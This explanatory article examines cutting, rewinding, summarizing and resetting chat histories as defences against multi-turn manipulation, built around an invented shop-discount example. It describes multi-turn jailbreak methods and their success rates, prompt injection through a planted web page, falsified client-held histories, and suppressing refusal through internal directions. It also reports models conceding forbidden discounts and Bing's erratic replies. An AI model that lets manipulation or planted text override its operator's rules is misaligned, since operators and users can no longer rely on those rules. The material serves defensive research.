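# Cutting, rewinding and summarizing conversations as AI safety measures, and their side effects

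## What a chat model sees, and the ways to shorten it

A chat model is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. The model stores nothing between replies. It writes each reply from the text it receives at that point, so whoever controls that text can remove parts of it.

An operator (the company or developer who runs a model in a product) can shorten a conversation to counter manipulation. If a user has spent ten messages talking a model out of following its rules, the operator can cut some of those messages, rewind to a point before them, or replace them with a summary. Any of these may remove the manipulation, but may also remove things the operator wanted to keep.

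### The conversation goes back to the model at every turn

Developers use a model through an API, which lets their program send text to the provider's computers and get a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless, meaning that the program sends the whole conversation every time. When a customer writes a fifth message, the program sends the first four messages and their replies again, followed by the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation so that the program sends only the newest message, but the model still reads everything, and OpenAI bills the earlier text again as input.

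A turn is one user message and the model's reply, including any searches or other tool use. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and a price of $8 per million input tokens. Each further reply in a conversation that nearly fills the window therefore costs about $8 for input, before any discount for cached text.

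People loosely use "the conversation" for both the transcript and the working context. The transcript is the full record of what took place. The working context is the text the model is given when it writes its next reply, and it may be much shorter. The harness, the program around the model that assembles the working context and runs the tools, determines how the two differ. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software Inspect, notes that shortening a conversation there changes only the model's input, while the agent keeps all messages. The sample code in OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) instead trims the stored history itself each time a message arrives, so the old turns are lost from the record unless another program has logged them.

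Let H be the history, the sequence of turns (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) in the transcript, and let C(H) be its shortened form. If the harness shortens nothing, C(H) = H. The next reply depends on the operator's fixed instructions (the system prompt), C(H) and the new message, so H can affect the reply only through what C(H) keeps.

### A discount in ten turns

Multi-turn manipulation means steering a model over several turns towards something it would refuse if asked directly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a harmless real case. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the model announced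 that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful had made the model too willing to grant requests. The model relied partly on notes because the shop's full history was too long for the context window, but Anthropic does not attribute the return of the discounts to a missing note.

In a simpler, invented case, a shop's AI assistant has a system prompt that forbids discounts above 10 percent. In turn 1 a customer asks about an $80 coffee grinder and tells the assistant not to place an order until she has confirmed her address. Her rule about orders is a standing instruction, which is given once and meant to hold for the rest of the session. In turn 2 she asks about the warranty. In turn 3 she asks for 30 percent off, and the assistant refuses.

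Without arguing, she mentions in turn 4 that she has shopped there for years, and in turn 5 the assistant agrees that loyal customers deserve something extra. In turn 6 she asks, out of curiosity, what the grinder would cost at 30 percent off, and the assistant works out $56. By turn 7 both are calling this "the loyalty price". Turn 8 is about delivery times. In turn 9 she asks whether the loyalty price still holds this week, and the assistant says it does. In turn 10 she asks for the grinder at that price and gets it.

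The same thing can happen with an honest customer. Suppose the assistant looks up a supplier's web page where someone has planted a sentence saying that every customer gets 30 percent off today. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document, web page or tool result that the model takes as an instruction. Once the page is in the history, the model reads it again at every later turn.

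### Four operations on the same history

Suppose the operator notices the discount after turn 10 and shortens the history before the customer's next message. The system prompt stays in every case, because the harness adds it again each time. Keeping chosen text word for word through every shortening, as the harness does here, is called pinning.

**Truncation** drops the oldest turns and keeps the rest word for word. If the operator keeps the last four, C(H) = (t₇, t₈, t₉, t₁₀). OpenAI's sample code scans back to the fourth-latest user message and drops everything before it, so it never cuts a turn in half. In the shop conversation, truncation is close to the worst choice. It removes the refusal and the remark that the $56 was only a matter of curiosity, but keeps the loyalty price, which now looks settled. Keeping fewer turns does not help, because the oldest turns always go first and the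 refusal is older than the loyalty price.

**Rewinding** returns the conversation to an earlier turn and discards everything after it. Going back to the end of turn 3 gives C(H) = (t₁, t₂, t₃), with the refusal as the last thing the model reads. This also removes the innocent question about delivery, and it requires somebody to know that the trouble began in turn 4. OpenAI's interface allows something similar, since a developer can continue from a stored earlier response, which forks the conversation.

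**Compaction** replaces older turns with a summary written by a model. That model, together with its prompt, is the compactor. If it summarizes the first eight turns as s and leaves the last two alone, C(H) = (s, t₉, t₁₀). The contents of the summary depend largely on what the compactor was told to look for. Under a default prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing*, the summary should include, among other things, the constraints the user specified and "any promises made to the user". A compactor that followed this prompt faithfully could well keep the customer's instruction about her address, and it could equally record the loyalty price as a promise.

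A **reset** clears the working context, so C(H) is empty and the customer starts over. If nobody tells her, it is a silent reset.

| Operation after turn 10 | What the model sees, besides the system prompt | Refusal (turn 3) | Address instruction (turn 1) | "Loyalty price" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Turns 1–10 | Present | Present | Present |
| Truncation to four turns | Turns 7–10 | Gone | Gone | Present |
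| Rewinding to turn 3 | Turns 1–3 | Present | Present | Gone |
| Compaction of turns 1–8 | A summary, then turns 9–10 | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary | Present |
| Reset | Nothing | Gone | Gone | Gone |

Compaction is the only method in the table that can add sentences nobody wrote in the conversation. After truncation or rewinding, every word in C(H) also appears in H. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the difference between generating and selecting, and proves that for some kinds of later question, a generated text needs less room than any selection of the original items. The saving grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

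A deployed summarizer can do much worse than the best possible summary. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, told Anthropic's compaction service that the only later use would be to ask whether a given item was among them, and then asked. The answers were close to guesswork. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording membership in a set, made far fewer errors at the same size, and a control experiment traced the service's errors to information lost in the compaction. A long list of arbitrary items is a hard test for something built to summarize work in progress, but the service had been told exactly what to preserve.

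### Most shortening is done to save space

Developers shorten conversations mainly because the context window is finite, tokens cost money, and models reason less well as the input grows, an effect known as context rot. A few uses are for safety, such as Microsoft's 2023 limit on the number of turns in a Bing chat and Anthropic's advice to developers to reset after a refusal. But much of the evidence about how shortening affects a conversation comes from compaction done for capacity, often in long coding or research tasks, and should be applied to a manipulated customer chat only with some care.

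OpenAI's *Context Engineering* shows how close the two purposes can be. It recommends summaries as "clean rooms" that correct or omit earlier mistakes, but also warns that a bad fact in the summary can poison what the model does afterwards. Which of these happens depends on whether the compactor recognizes that the fact is bad.

In many products compaction starts by itself at a token threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide to an earlier version of the feature, sets out the steps:

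1. The API detects that the input has passed the trigger.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The API puts the summary into a marked block.
4. The model continues its reply from the shortened context, and on later requests the API drops everything before the block.

The default trigger in that version was 150,000 tokens, and the minimum was 50,000. An example from OpenAI sets the trigger at 200,000. OpenAI's summaries are encrypted, so the operator cannot read them. By default, Inspect compacts when the input reaches 90 percent of the window. A ten-turn chat about a coffee grinder would fall far short of all these thresholds, so an operator worried about such a chat would have to request compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends this on-demand version over the automatic one. With it, the developer's program controls when compaction happens and can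 keep the latest turns word for word.

Long sessions are compacted repeatedly, and each round works on the output of the one before, so it can't restore what an earlier summary left out. The harness could in principle summarize the stored transcript again for every message, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing time per message, for an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary on Claude Fable 5. Most deployed agents therefore store the full transcript but never work from it again.

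Clearing old tool results takes less computation than summarizing, because no model has to write anything, but it is cruder. In Anthropic's version, once the input passes 100,000 tokens, the API keeps the three latest tool results and replaces each older one with a note that it has been removed. The record of the model's call stays visible by default, and the developer can exempt chosen tools. The rule removes results by age, regardless of content. It would eventually remove the supplier's page with the planted sentence, but if the assistant had already told the customer that everyone gets 30 percent off today, that reply would remain. Some harnesses combine the methods. The coding agent Claude Code tries less demanding steps, such as compressing large tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

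### Who holds the history

A history is client-held if the program that calls the model keeps it and sends it in, and server-held if the provider keeps it. The Claude interface uses client-held histories by default, and Anthropic tells developers that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude. Supplying such replies has ordinary uses, but the model reads whatever history it receives as the real one. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* warns that a client-supplied history can be falsified. Providers can avoid this risk by keeping the history on their servers, or reduce it by signing the history.

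When a shop cuts turns from a customer's conversation with its chat model, she may be able to put them back if the conversation is stored in an app on her phone, but she cannot if it is stored on the shop's own server.

Server-held histories also differ in how long they last. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and keeps items in its conversation objects for longer. Anthropic introduced server-held message threads on November 2, 2026, mainly to make requests smaller and faster. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so it can't replace a saved transcript.

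Anthropic has also begun to check part of what clients send. Its models produce reasoning before they answer, which the API sends to the client in encrypted form and the client returns with the next request. On recent models, the API accepts this reasoning only if the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. Otherwise it reports an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the reasoning and continues. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. It does not guarantee that the conversation is unedited, because the API still accepts an edited history once the reasoning is dropped.

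An honest operator who cuts early turns from a history stored on the client can lose the reasoning attached to every later turn, whereas clearing history on Anthropic's own servers leaves that reasoning usable. In one case, developers discard reasoning deliberately. Anthropic's technical guide tells those who remove injected text from a history to also remove all the model's reasoning after the point where the text first appeared.

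After turn 10 of the shop conversation, the operator's choice depends on four questions. How much of the manipulation does a given cut undo? What remains in the shortened history, whether in the turns it keeps or in the summary? What is lost along with the manipulation, such as the refusal, the address instruction, or the record an investigator would want later? How will the customer react if the shop tells her, and if it doesn't?

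## How earlier turns change a model's later answers

Cutting a conversation can help only if the earlier text affects what the model writes next. In the shop conversation, both the history and the customer's wording changed between the refusal in turn 3 and the sale in turn 10. By turn 10, she was asking for "the loyalty price" and no longer mentioned a discount.

Cutting the history removes the earlier turns but leaves the latest message unchanged. To find out what a cut can achieve, researchers therefore have to keep that message fixed and change only the turns before it.

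### The same question after a different history

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with their STAR framework in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. A second model wrote the user's side of each conversation and tried to manipulate the tested model over several turns. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation counted as a safety failure if a reply scored 5 within the turn limit. On 50 harmful requests, the failure rate was 94.5 percent for GPT-4o, 74.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89.0 percent for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

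Li and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure one at a time, testing Llama-3-8B on a second set of 100 requests. Removing the accumulated history, so that the model received each message alone, cut the failure rate by 25.5 percent, more than removing any other part did. An operator who deleted every earlier turn would therefore have prevented roughly a quarter of these failures. They report a failure rate of 94.0 percent for the full procedure on those requests. If that was the starting point, about 70 percent of the requests still ended in failure without the history. Each message still carried its own framing of the request, and the procedure could try several times.

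In a more direct test, they kept the final question word for word and altered the scenes that came before it. Shuffling the scenes lowered compliance substantially, although the model still received the same content. Cutting each scene to its first 30 or 50 percent also lowered compliance. But a shuffled or half-missing story is harder to continue, and less useful answers score lower, so some of the drop may have little to do with refusals.

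Li and colleagues also truncated the conversation, keeping only the latest scenes. Keeping the last two scenes led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, so an operator can't assume that cutting more turns always makes the next answer safer. They suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once its opening is gone. A related measure, the effective horizon, is the smallest number of the latest user messages needed to reproduce the result in a new conversation.

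Adding a refusal to the history lowered compliance at every position tested, most strongly when the refusal came late or replaced the first scene. Truncation that removes the assistant's refusal could therefore make the shop's problem worse.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. At least one of the results does not hold for all of the newer models.

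### An earlier refusal does not protect every model

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. For each of 60 requests, it compared conversations that ended with that request and differed only in the turn before it. The requests were mild by the standards of safety research. Each asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, a kind of opinion models often decline to give.

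All nine models complied less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. A longer history therefore does not by itself make a model more compliant.

The effect of a refusal varied by model. After refusing a request on an unrelated topic, five of the nine models complied significantly less often, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied more often, by 16.8 and 10.7 points respectively. The models differed more when they had just refused a more extreme version of the same request. Compliance then rose from 29.3 to 65.8 percent for Opus 5 and fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

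Jordan's gains did not extend to more dangerous material. This was tested with requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A refused larger request did not significantly raise compliance on any of the six models tested, and it lowered compliance by 13.3 points on Opus 5. An earlier refusal may still be worth keeping in the working context for requests like these, but an operator would need to check the effect on the model in use.

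### What changes inside the model

Some of these effects are visible in the long lists of numbers that each of a model's layers, or processing stages, computes from the text. Researchers average these lists separately for prompts that the model should refuse and for harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the refusal direction as the difference between the two averages.

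Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let x be the list of numbers for a new text. The dot product x · r measures how far x points towards refusal. Researchers can make a model refuse by adding a multiple of r to x, or suppress refusals by subtracting the part of x that lies along r.

Li and colleagues tracked this value at the last layer of Llama-3-8B:

| Point in the conversation | Value along the refusal direction |
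|---|---|
| Harmful question asked directly | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.0081 |

The value falls at every step, but about 94 percent of the fall comes with the first turn. If the same holds for other manipulated conversations, removing the second and third turns would do little while the first remained, so a rewind would have to go back to before the manipulation began.

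The first turn also replaced the direct question with a reworded one, so the drop from 2.35 to 0.13 reflects both the wording and the conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, though with a different refusal signal. The harmful request stayed the same, and one harmless question on a related topic, with the model's answer, came before it. The signal's activation fell only from 93.0 to 89.5 percent, so a harmless earlier turn did little to weaken refusal, as in Jordan's experiment.

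Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that it involves more than one. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that write out reasoning before they answer, refusal depends on both the internal numbers and the written reasoning. Reasoning kept from earlier turns might therefore carry a manipulation forward even after the operator has deleted the message that started it. This fits Anthropic's advice to remove all reasoning written after an injected text first appeared.

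In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied how the number of earlier turns changes a model's internal representation of an answer. They started from five conversations in which gradually escalating questions had led to a harmful answer. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless answers using only the model's internal representations, and it was right more than 99 percent of the time on new single-turn examples. Then they gave the model the same final answer together with the last k turns of the conversation, increasing k from 1 to the full length.

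As k grew, the classifier labelled less of the answer as harmful, with the steepest fall usually between k = 1 and k = 2. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that each message in such a conversation looks harmless given what came before, so the model never reaches the internal state in which it would refuse. By the end, it has all the information it needs to write the harmful answer and still represents that answer as benign. The $56 in the shop conversation works similarly, as harmless arithmetic that could serve as a known price in later turns.

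In these conversations, one extra turn made the answer look much more harmless. That seems to conflict with the STAR result, in which two scenes produced less compliance than one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model a finished answer and measured how it represented the text, whereas STAR measured whether a model would write such an answer. Five conversations and two versions of Llama-3-8B are a narrow basis for a general rule about how many turns to cut.

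One of the two versions had extra training against harmful answers. In earlier research, single-turn attacks it had not seen in training succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on average. Automated escalating conversations succeeded 54.2 percent of the time. Training on isolated requests evidently protected the model less well against attacks that build over several turns, and shortening the history might help to prevent these.

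The same researchers also put the earlier conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the model's replies as its own. The classifier's results barely changed. In these two models, the content of the history mattered far more than who appeared to have written it. If that holds for other models, a summary that repeats the content could have much the same effect as the original turns.

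On ordinary tasks, a model's own earlier replies seem to affect its later answers in some conversations but not in others. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with "Acknowledged", which raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Whether a correction can work while the old text remains

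An operator who notices the loyalty price could also leave the history unchanged and tell the assistant that no such price exists. Whether this is enough depends on how the model drifts, meaning how its answers gradually depart from the goal or rules it started with.

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that drift cannot reverse until someone clears the context. The argument runs as follows:

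1. Each reply contains guesses about what the user wants beyond the literal message.
2. The reply stays in the context, so the model draws on those guesses when it interprets the next message.
3. Over time the answers depend more on earlier replies and less on what the user has just written.
4. A correction adds a message but leaves the uncorrected text in place, so it can slow drift but cannot undo it.

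Yao adds that corrections can even make things worse at a late stage. In Yao's example, a tired user keeps refusing to write a report for work. The model treats each refusal as a reason to find an easier way to write it, and finally cites the user's continued chatting as evidence that they want to go on. According to Yao, only ending the conversation stops the process.

Yao describes the framework as qualitative and says that no controlled experiment has tested it. The fourth step also needs more support, because old text can stay in the context while its influence shrinks, for example when a later message outweighs it. Whether this happens has to be measured.

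Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, did measure it, and found that drift levelled off. At each turn t, they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next pieces of text, qₜ, with those of a reference model, pₜ. The reference was GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

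Dₜ = D_KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

They model its course from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here gₜ is a systematic push that depends on the current level of drift, ηₜ is random variation no larger than ε, and δₜ is the effect of a correction such as a goal reminder. If gₜ pushes drift up when it is low and down when it is high, drift settles around a level D*, at which the expected change is zero. From this they derive a bound:

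|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ), with 0 < λ < 1

The first term on the right shrinks with every turn, so the starting point matters less over time. The second depends on the random variation and on δ̄, the average strength of the corrections. Dongre and colleagues offer the bound as an illustration. It can't hold literally when the corrections are stronger than the random variation, because the right-hand side would eventually become negative and the left-hand side is never negative.

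Their experiments used two kinds of conversation. In a writing task, the model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit over eight turns, while new messages asked for increasingly personal and informal writing. In simulated shop and airline conversations, the tested model played a customer with a fixed goal, and the researchers restated that goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile. The last column below gives the level at which drift would settle, estimated by fitting a line to its turn-by-turn changes.

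| Model | Average divergence as simulated customer, without → with reminders | Judge's score, without → with | Fitted level of drift, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 | 20.4 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 | 14.8 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 1.8 → 0.6 |

Reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent and raised the judge's scores by a larger percentage. The fitted level for Llama-3.1-70B went up, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift in the fitted levels.

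The fitted line has the form Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, and the level in the table is −a/b. Values that vary at random around a fixed average give b = −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Without reminders, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two look much like random fluctuation, which is evidence against runaway drift but only weak evidence that something pulls drift back towards its level, as Dongre and colleagues infer from the negative values of b. With reminders, b for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which in the fitted equation means swings that grow from turn to turn, so drift would not settle at its level of 17.6.

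A single example from the writing task challenges Yao's strict claim. Given a limit of 130 words, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 words in turn 2 and 160 in turn 3. After a reminder in turn 4, it wrote about 125, although both overlong answers were still in the context. Yao could reply that such a recovery might not last, and in some of the simulated customer conversations, drift did resume after a reminder.

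Drift does not always level off either. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested four open-weight models on problems whose constraints accumulated over several turns. The models rarely contradicted themselves after structured feedback, but they dropped earlier commitments, and this compounded as the conversation went on. Accuracy fell steeply even for the strongest of the four. A test of keeping to a format for eight turns may be too short and too easy to reveal this.

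*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) is more relevant to manipulation, because its conversations repeatedly pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Its "reset" appears to be a final instruction to answer factually, with the earlier pressure still in the history. After that instruction, the average gap between the model's answers and full recovery was still 0.303 across 14 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was −0.007 after a neutral history of the same length, so the length of the conversation was not the cause. Repeated pressure towards the correct answer did no comparable harm.

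If Yao is right, telling the assistant that there is no loyalty price would help only for a while. The shop would have to remove all the text in which the idea of that price developed, because leaving some of it would leave some of the drift. If Dongre and colleagues are right, the shop could restate the 10 percent limit every few turns and keep the whole conversation, including the customer's instruction about her address. It would need to cut text only if drift stayed too high despite the reminders.

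The experiments support a position between the two. A correction can work while the old text remains, but it may work only partly, especially after a user has pushed for one specific answer. If the rule is to keep a formal tone, following it more often is an improvement. But when the rule forbids a discount or dangerous instructions, even one failure may be unacceptable, and a 10 percent fall in average divergence is little evidence of how often failures will happen. The case for removing the text is stronger for these rules, and the shop could also do both by rewinding to turn 3 and restating the limit. To choose between a reminder and a cut, the shop would need a comparison of the two on the same conversation, which neither Yao nor Dongre and colleagues made.

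## Truncation: how much manipulation survives when old turns are dropped

Truncation is easy to automate because it depends only on the age of each turn. Nobody has to notice the manipulation or find where it began. A sliding window drops the oldest turns whenever a new one would take the conversation over a set size. A turn limit instead ends the conversation after a fixed number of turns, and the user starts again with an empty history.

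### What a sliding window drops

Suppose the shop's harness shows the assistant only the four latest user messages, counting the new one, and the replies between them. In general, if a window holds w user messages, the model can see the text of turn r up to turn r + w − 1, and loses it at turn r + w. With w = 4, the shop conversation goes like this:

1. Up to turn 4, the assistant sees everything.
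2. At turn 5, turn 1 drops out, and the customer's instruction about her address goes with it.
3. At turn 7, turn 3 drops out, so the assistant no longer sees its refusal. It still sees the remark about her loyalty, its own agreement and the $56.
4. At turn 10, when she orders the grinder, the assistant sees the loyalty price, a question about delivery and its own assurance that the price still holds.

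The assistant still has the 10 percent rule from the system prompt, but no record of having applied it to this customer.

The window would eventually drop the loyalty price too, since turn 7 disappears at turn 11. But the customer and the assistant both mentioned the price again in turn 9, which stays visible until turn 12, and each further mention keeps the price visible longer. A sliding window removes what people stop mentioning, and a customer who wants a discount has good reason to keep mentioning it.

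Google offers such a window in its Live API for spoken and video conversations. According to *Manage sessions for the Live API*, a guide from Google's app development platform Firebase, the server either discards the oldest turns or summarizes them, and always keeps the system instructions at the start. Firebase also specifies that the shortened context begins with a user turn, so it never starts with a reply whose question is missing.

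By default, OpenAI's main interface returns an error if the input is too long for the model. If developers choose the "auto" setting, it instead drops items from the beginning until the rest fits. It may start cutting sooner than developers expect. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that "auto" cut any input above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the models' limits. In OpenAI's voice interface, the setting for how much to keep counts only "post-instruction" tokens. In another forum thread, *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, a user interpreted this to mean that the system prompt is kept.

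Like the compaction thresholds, these windows depend on the amount of text. An operator who wants to use truncation as a safety measure in short chats has to count turns instead, as Microsoft did in 2023.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a new version of its search engine Bing, which included a chat model, with a limited group of users. Some of them soon posted disturbing conversations. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes two. In one, the model declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and told him that his marriage was unhappy. In the other, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have lost my trust and respect."

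In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft blamed long sessions of 15 or more questions. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages, though this took "a lot of prompting". Picking up the user's tone in this way is close to multi-turn manipulation, whether or not the user intended it.

On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that "context needs to be cleared so the model won't get confused", and reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

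Other users objected, and after four days, on February 21, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributes the original limit to "a handful of cases" and acknowledges that many users wanted longer chats back. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cites a spokesperson as saying that 90 percent of sessions so far had had fewer than 15 messages. If a turn counts as two messages, about one session in ten had gone past seven turns, more than either limit allowed.

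| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also worked on the cause of the confusion. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model sometimes couldn't tell its own answers from search results and users' questions, so Microsoft added tags that marked who had said what. The limit then rose to 20 turns. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* reports the last increase in the table.

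In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limit on turns per chat for paying business customers of Copilot, the new name for its chat products (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Features in Copilot*, from about the same period, still lists a limit of 30 turns per chat for business users without the subscription. The free consumer version seems to have had no limit either by October 2024. In a support-forum post, a user called Chobitsu (2024) said a recent update had removed it, and described a conversation that eventually stopped working after about 10,000 messages.

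The notices about the limits contain figures on how long people chatted but none on whether the replies improved. The limit prevented sessions as long as those Microsoft had found troublesome, at least until the company raised it to 20 turns. It was a stopgap for a confused model, and Microsoft loosened it as the model got better.

A limit of five turns would have been too high to prevent deliberate manipulation. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a multi-turn safety test, found that models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. Stopping at about that point wouldn't block every attack, because some automated methods succeed sooner. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) tested 159 harmful requests with one such method, X-Teaming, which adapts each message to the model's last reply. If five turns weren't enough, X-Teaming got up to five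 more in the same conversation.

| Model | Success within 5 turns | Success within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% |

A five-turn limit would have prevented the difference between the columns, which averages 8.8 percentage points, or 14.2 points with another method, ActorBreaker. For every model and both methods, more than half of the successes came in the first five turns. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of turns. But X-Teaming sent several queries per turn on average, so a service that counted every message would have stopped it earlier.

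### How many of the latest messages are enough

A sliding window can only undo manipulation that depends on the turns it drops. Wei and colleagues measured this dependence with the effective horizon.

They started from conversations in which an automated method had got a model to answer a harmful request. Let q₁, …, qⱼ be the user messages up to turn j, and vⱼ the score that a judge gave the reply at that turn. The researchers took the last k messages, word for word, and sent them one after another in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. If ṽⱼ,ₖ is the score at the end of this replay, the effective horizon is

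H_eff(q₁, …, qⱼ) = min { k : ṽⱼ,ₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε }

where ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as the same result. Dividing by the length of the conversation gives the effective-horizon ratio, H_eff / j. A ratio of 1 means that the replay needed every message. If even the full replay falls short, the horizon is undefined.

One example is a five-turn conversation that ended with the model writing demeaning remarks about poor people. The full conversation scored 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5, so the effective horizon was 2 of the 5 turns, a ratio of 0.4.

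The main comparison used 200 harmful requests and conversations of at most five turns. It tested X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B and another automated method, TROJail, against Llama-3.1-8B. In successful two-turn conversations, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so in more than half of these cases the last message alone was enough. For longer conversations, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6.

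Few of the X-Teaming conversations had succeeded only at the fifth turn, so Wei and colleagues repeated that test with 1,500 behaviours. This produced 111 successful five-turn conversations with a mean ratio of 0.512, which means the replays needed about 2.6 of the five messages on average.

A window that keeps the last four turns would therefore often keep everything the manipulation needed. The mean of 2.56 sets a minimum for how often. If f is the share of conversations that needed all five messages, and the others needed at least one, the mean is at least 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f. This means f can't be more than 0.39, so the last four messages were enough in at least 61 percent of the conversations with a defined horizon. The same reasoning gives at least 48 percent for the last three messages and 22 percent for the last two. The true shares may be a good deal higher, because these minimums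 assume the least favourable spread around the mean.

### From a replay to a working window

A replay discards the model's old replies and lets it answer afresh, while a sliding window keeps the recent ones. In the shop conversation, a new assistant that received only the customer's last two messages might well answer that it had no record of a loyalty price. A four-message window would still include the assistant's earlier reply confirming the price. More of the manipulation would then survive truncation than the effective horizon suggests.

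Replaying messages can also overstate how much manipulation survives truncation. The replayed messages came from conversations in which the model had seen every earlier turn. If a window had limited what it saw from the start, its replies might have been different, and the method might never have found messages that worked. Wei and colleagues similarly say that the early turns may have helped to find the later ones.

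It is also unclear what happens beyond five turns. The ratio fell as conversations got longer, but the number of messages needed rose, from about 1.5 in two-turn conversations to 2.6 in five-turn ones. A four-message window would often cut something essential if half of the history were still needed after ten turns, but not if the number needed levelled off at about three. The estimates depend on the judge that scored the replies and on two open-weight models that were no longer new when the study appeared.

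No published study seems to have tested truncation directly as a defence by running the same manipulation against a model with and without a sliding window. Wei and colleagues' review of multi-turn defences lists systems that look for harmful intent across the whole dialogue, add up evidence of risk, rewrite replies or block a turn. None of them shortens the history, and most need it. One of these systems, TurnGate, checks the conversation at each turn and either lets it continue or stops it. Wei and colleagues' version, with the full training signal and an adjusted threshold, missed 22 percent of harmful conversations and blocked 22 percent of harmless ones. An operator could give the model a short window and such a monitor the full transcript, but this combination is also untested.

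### Why one study found that cutting helped

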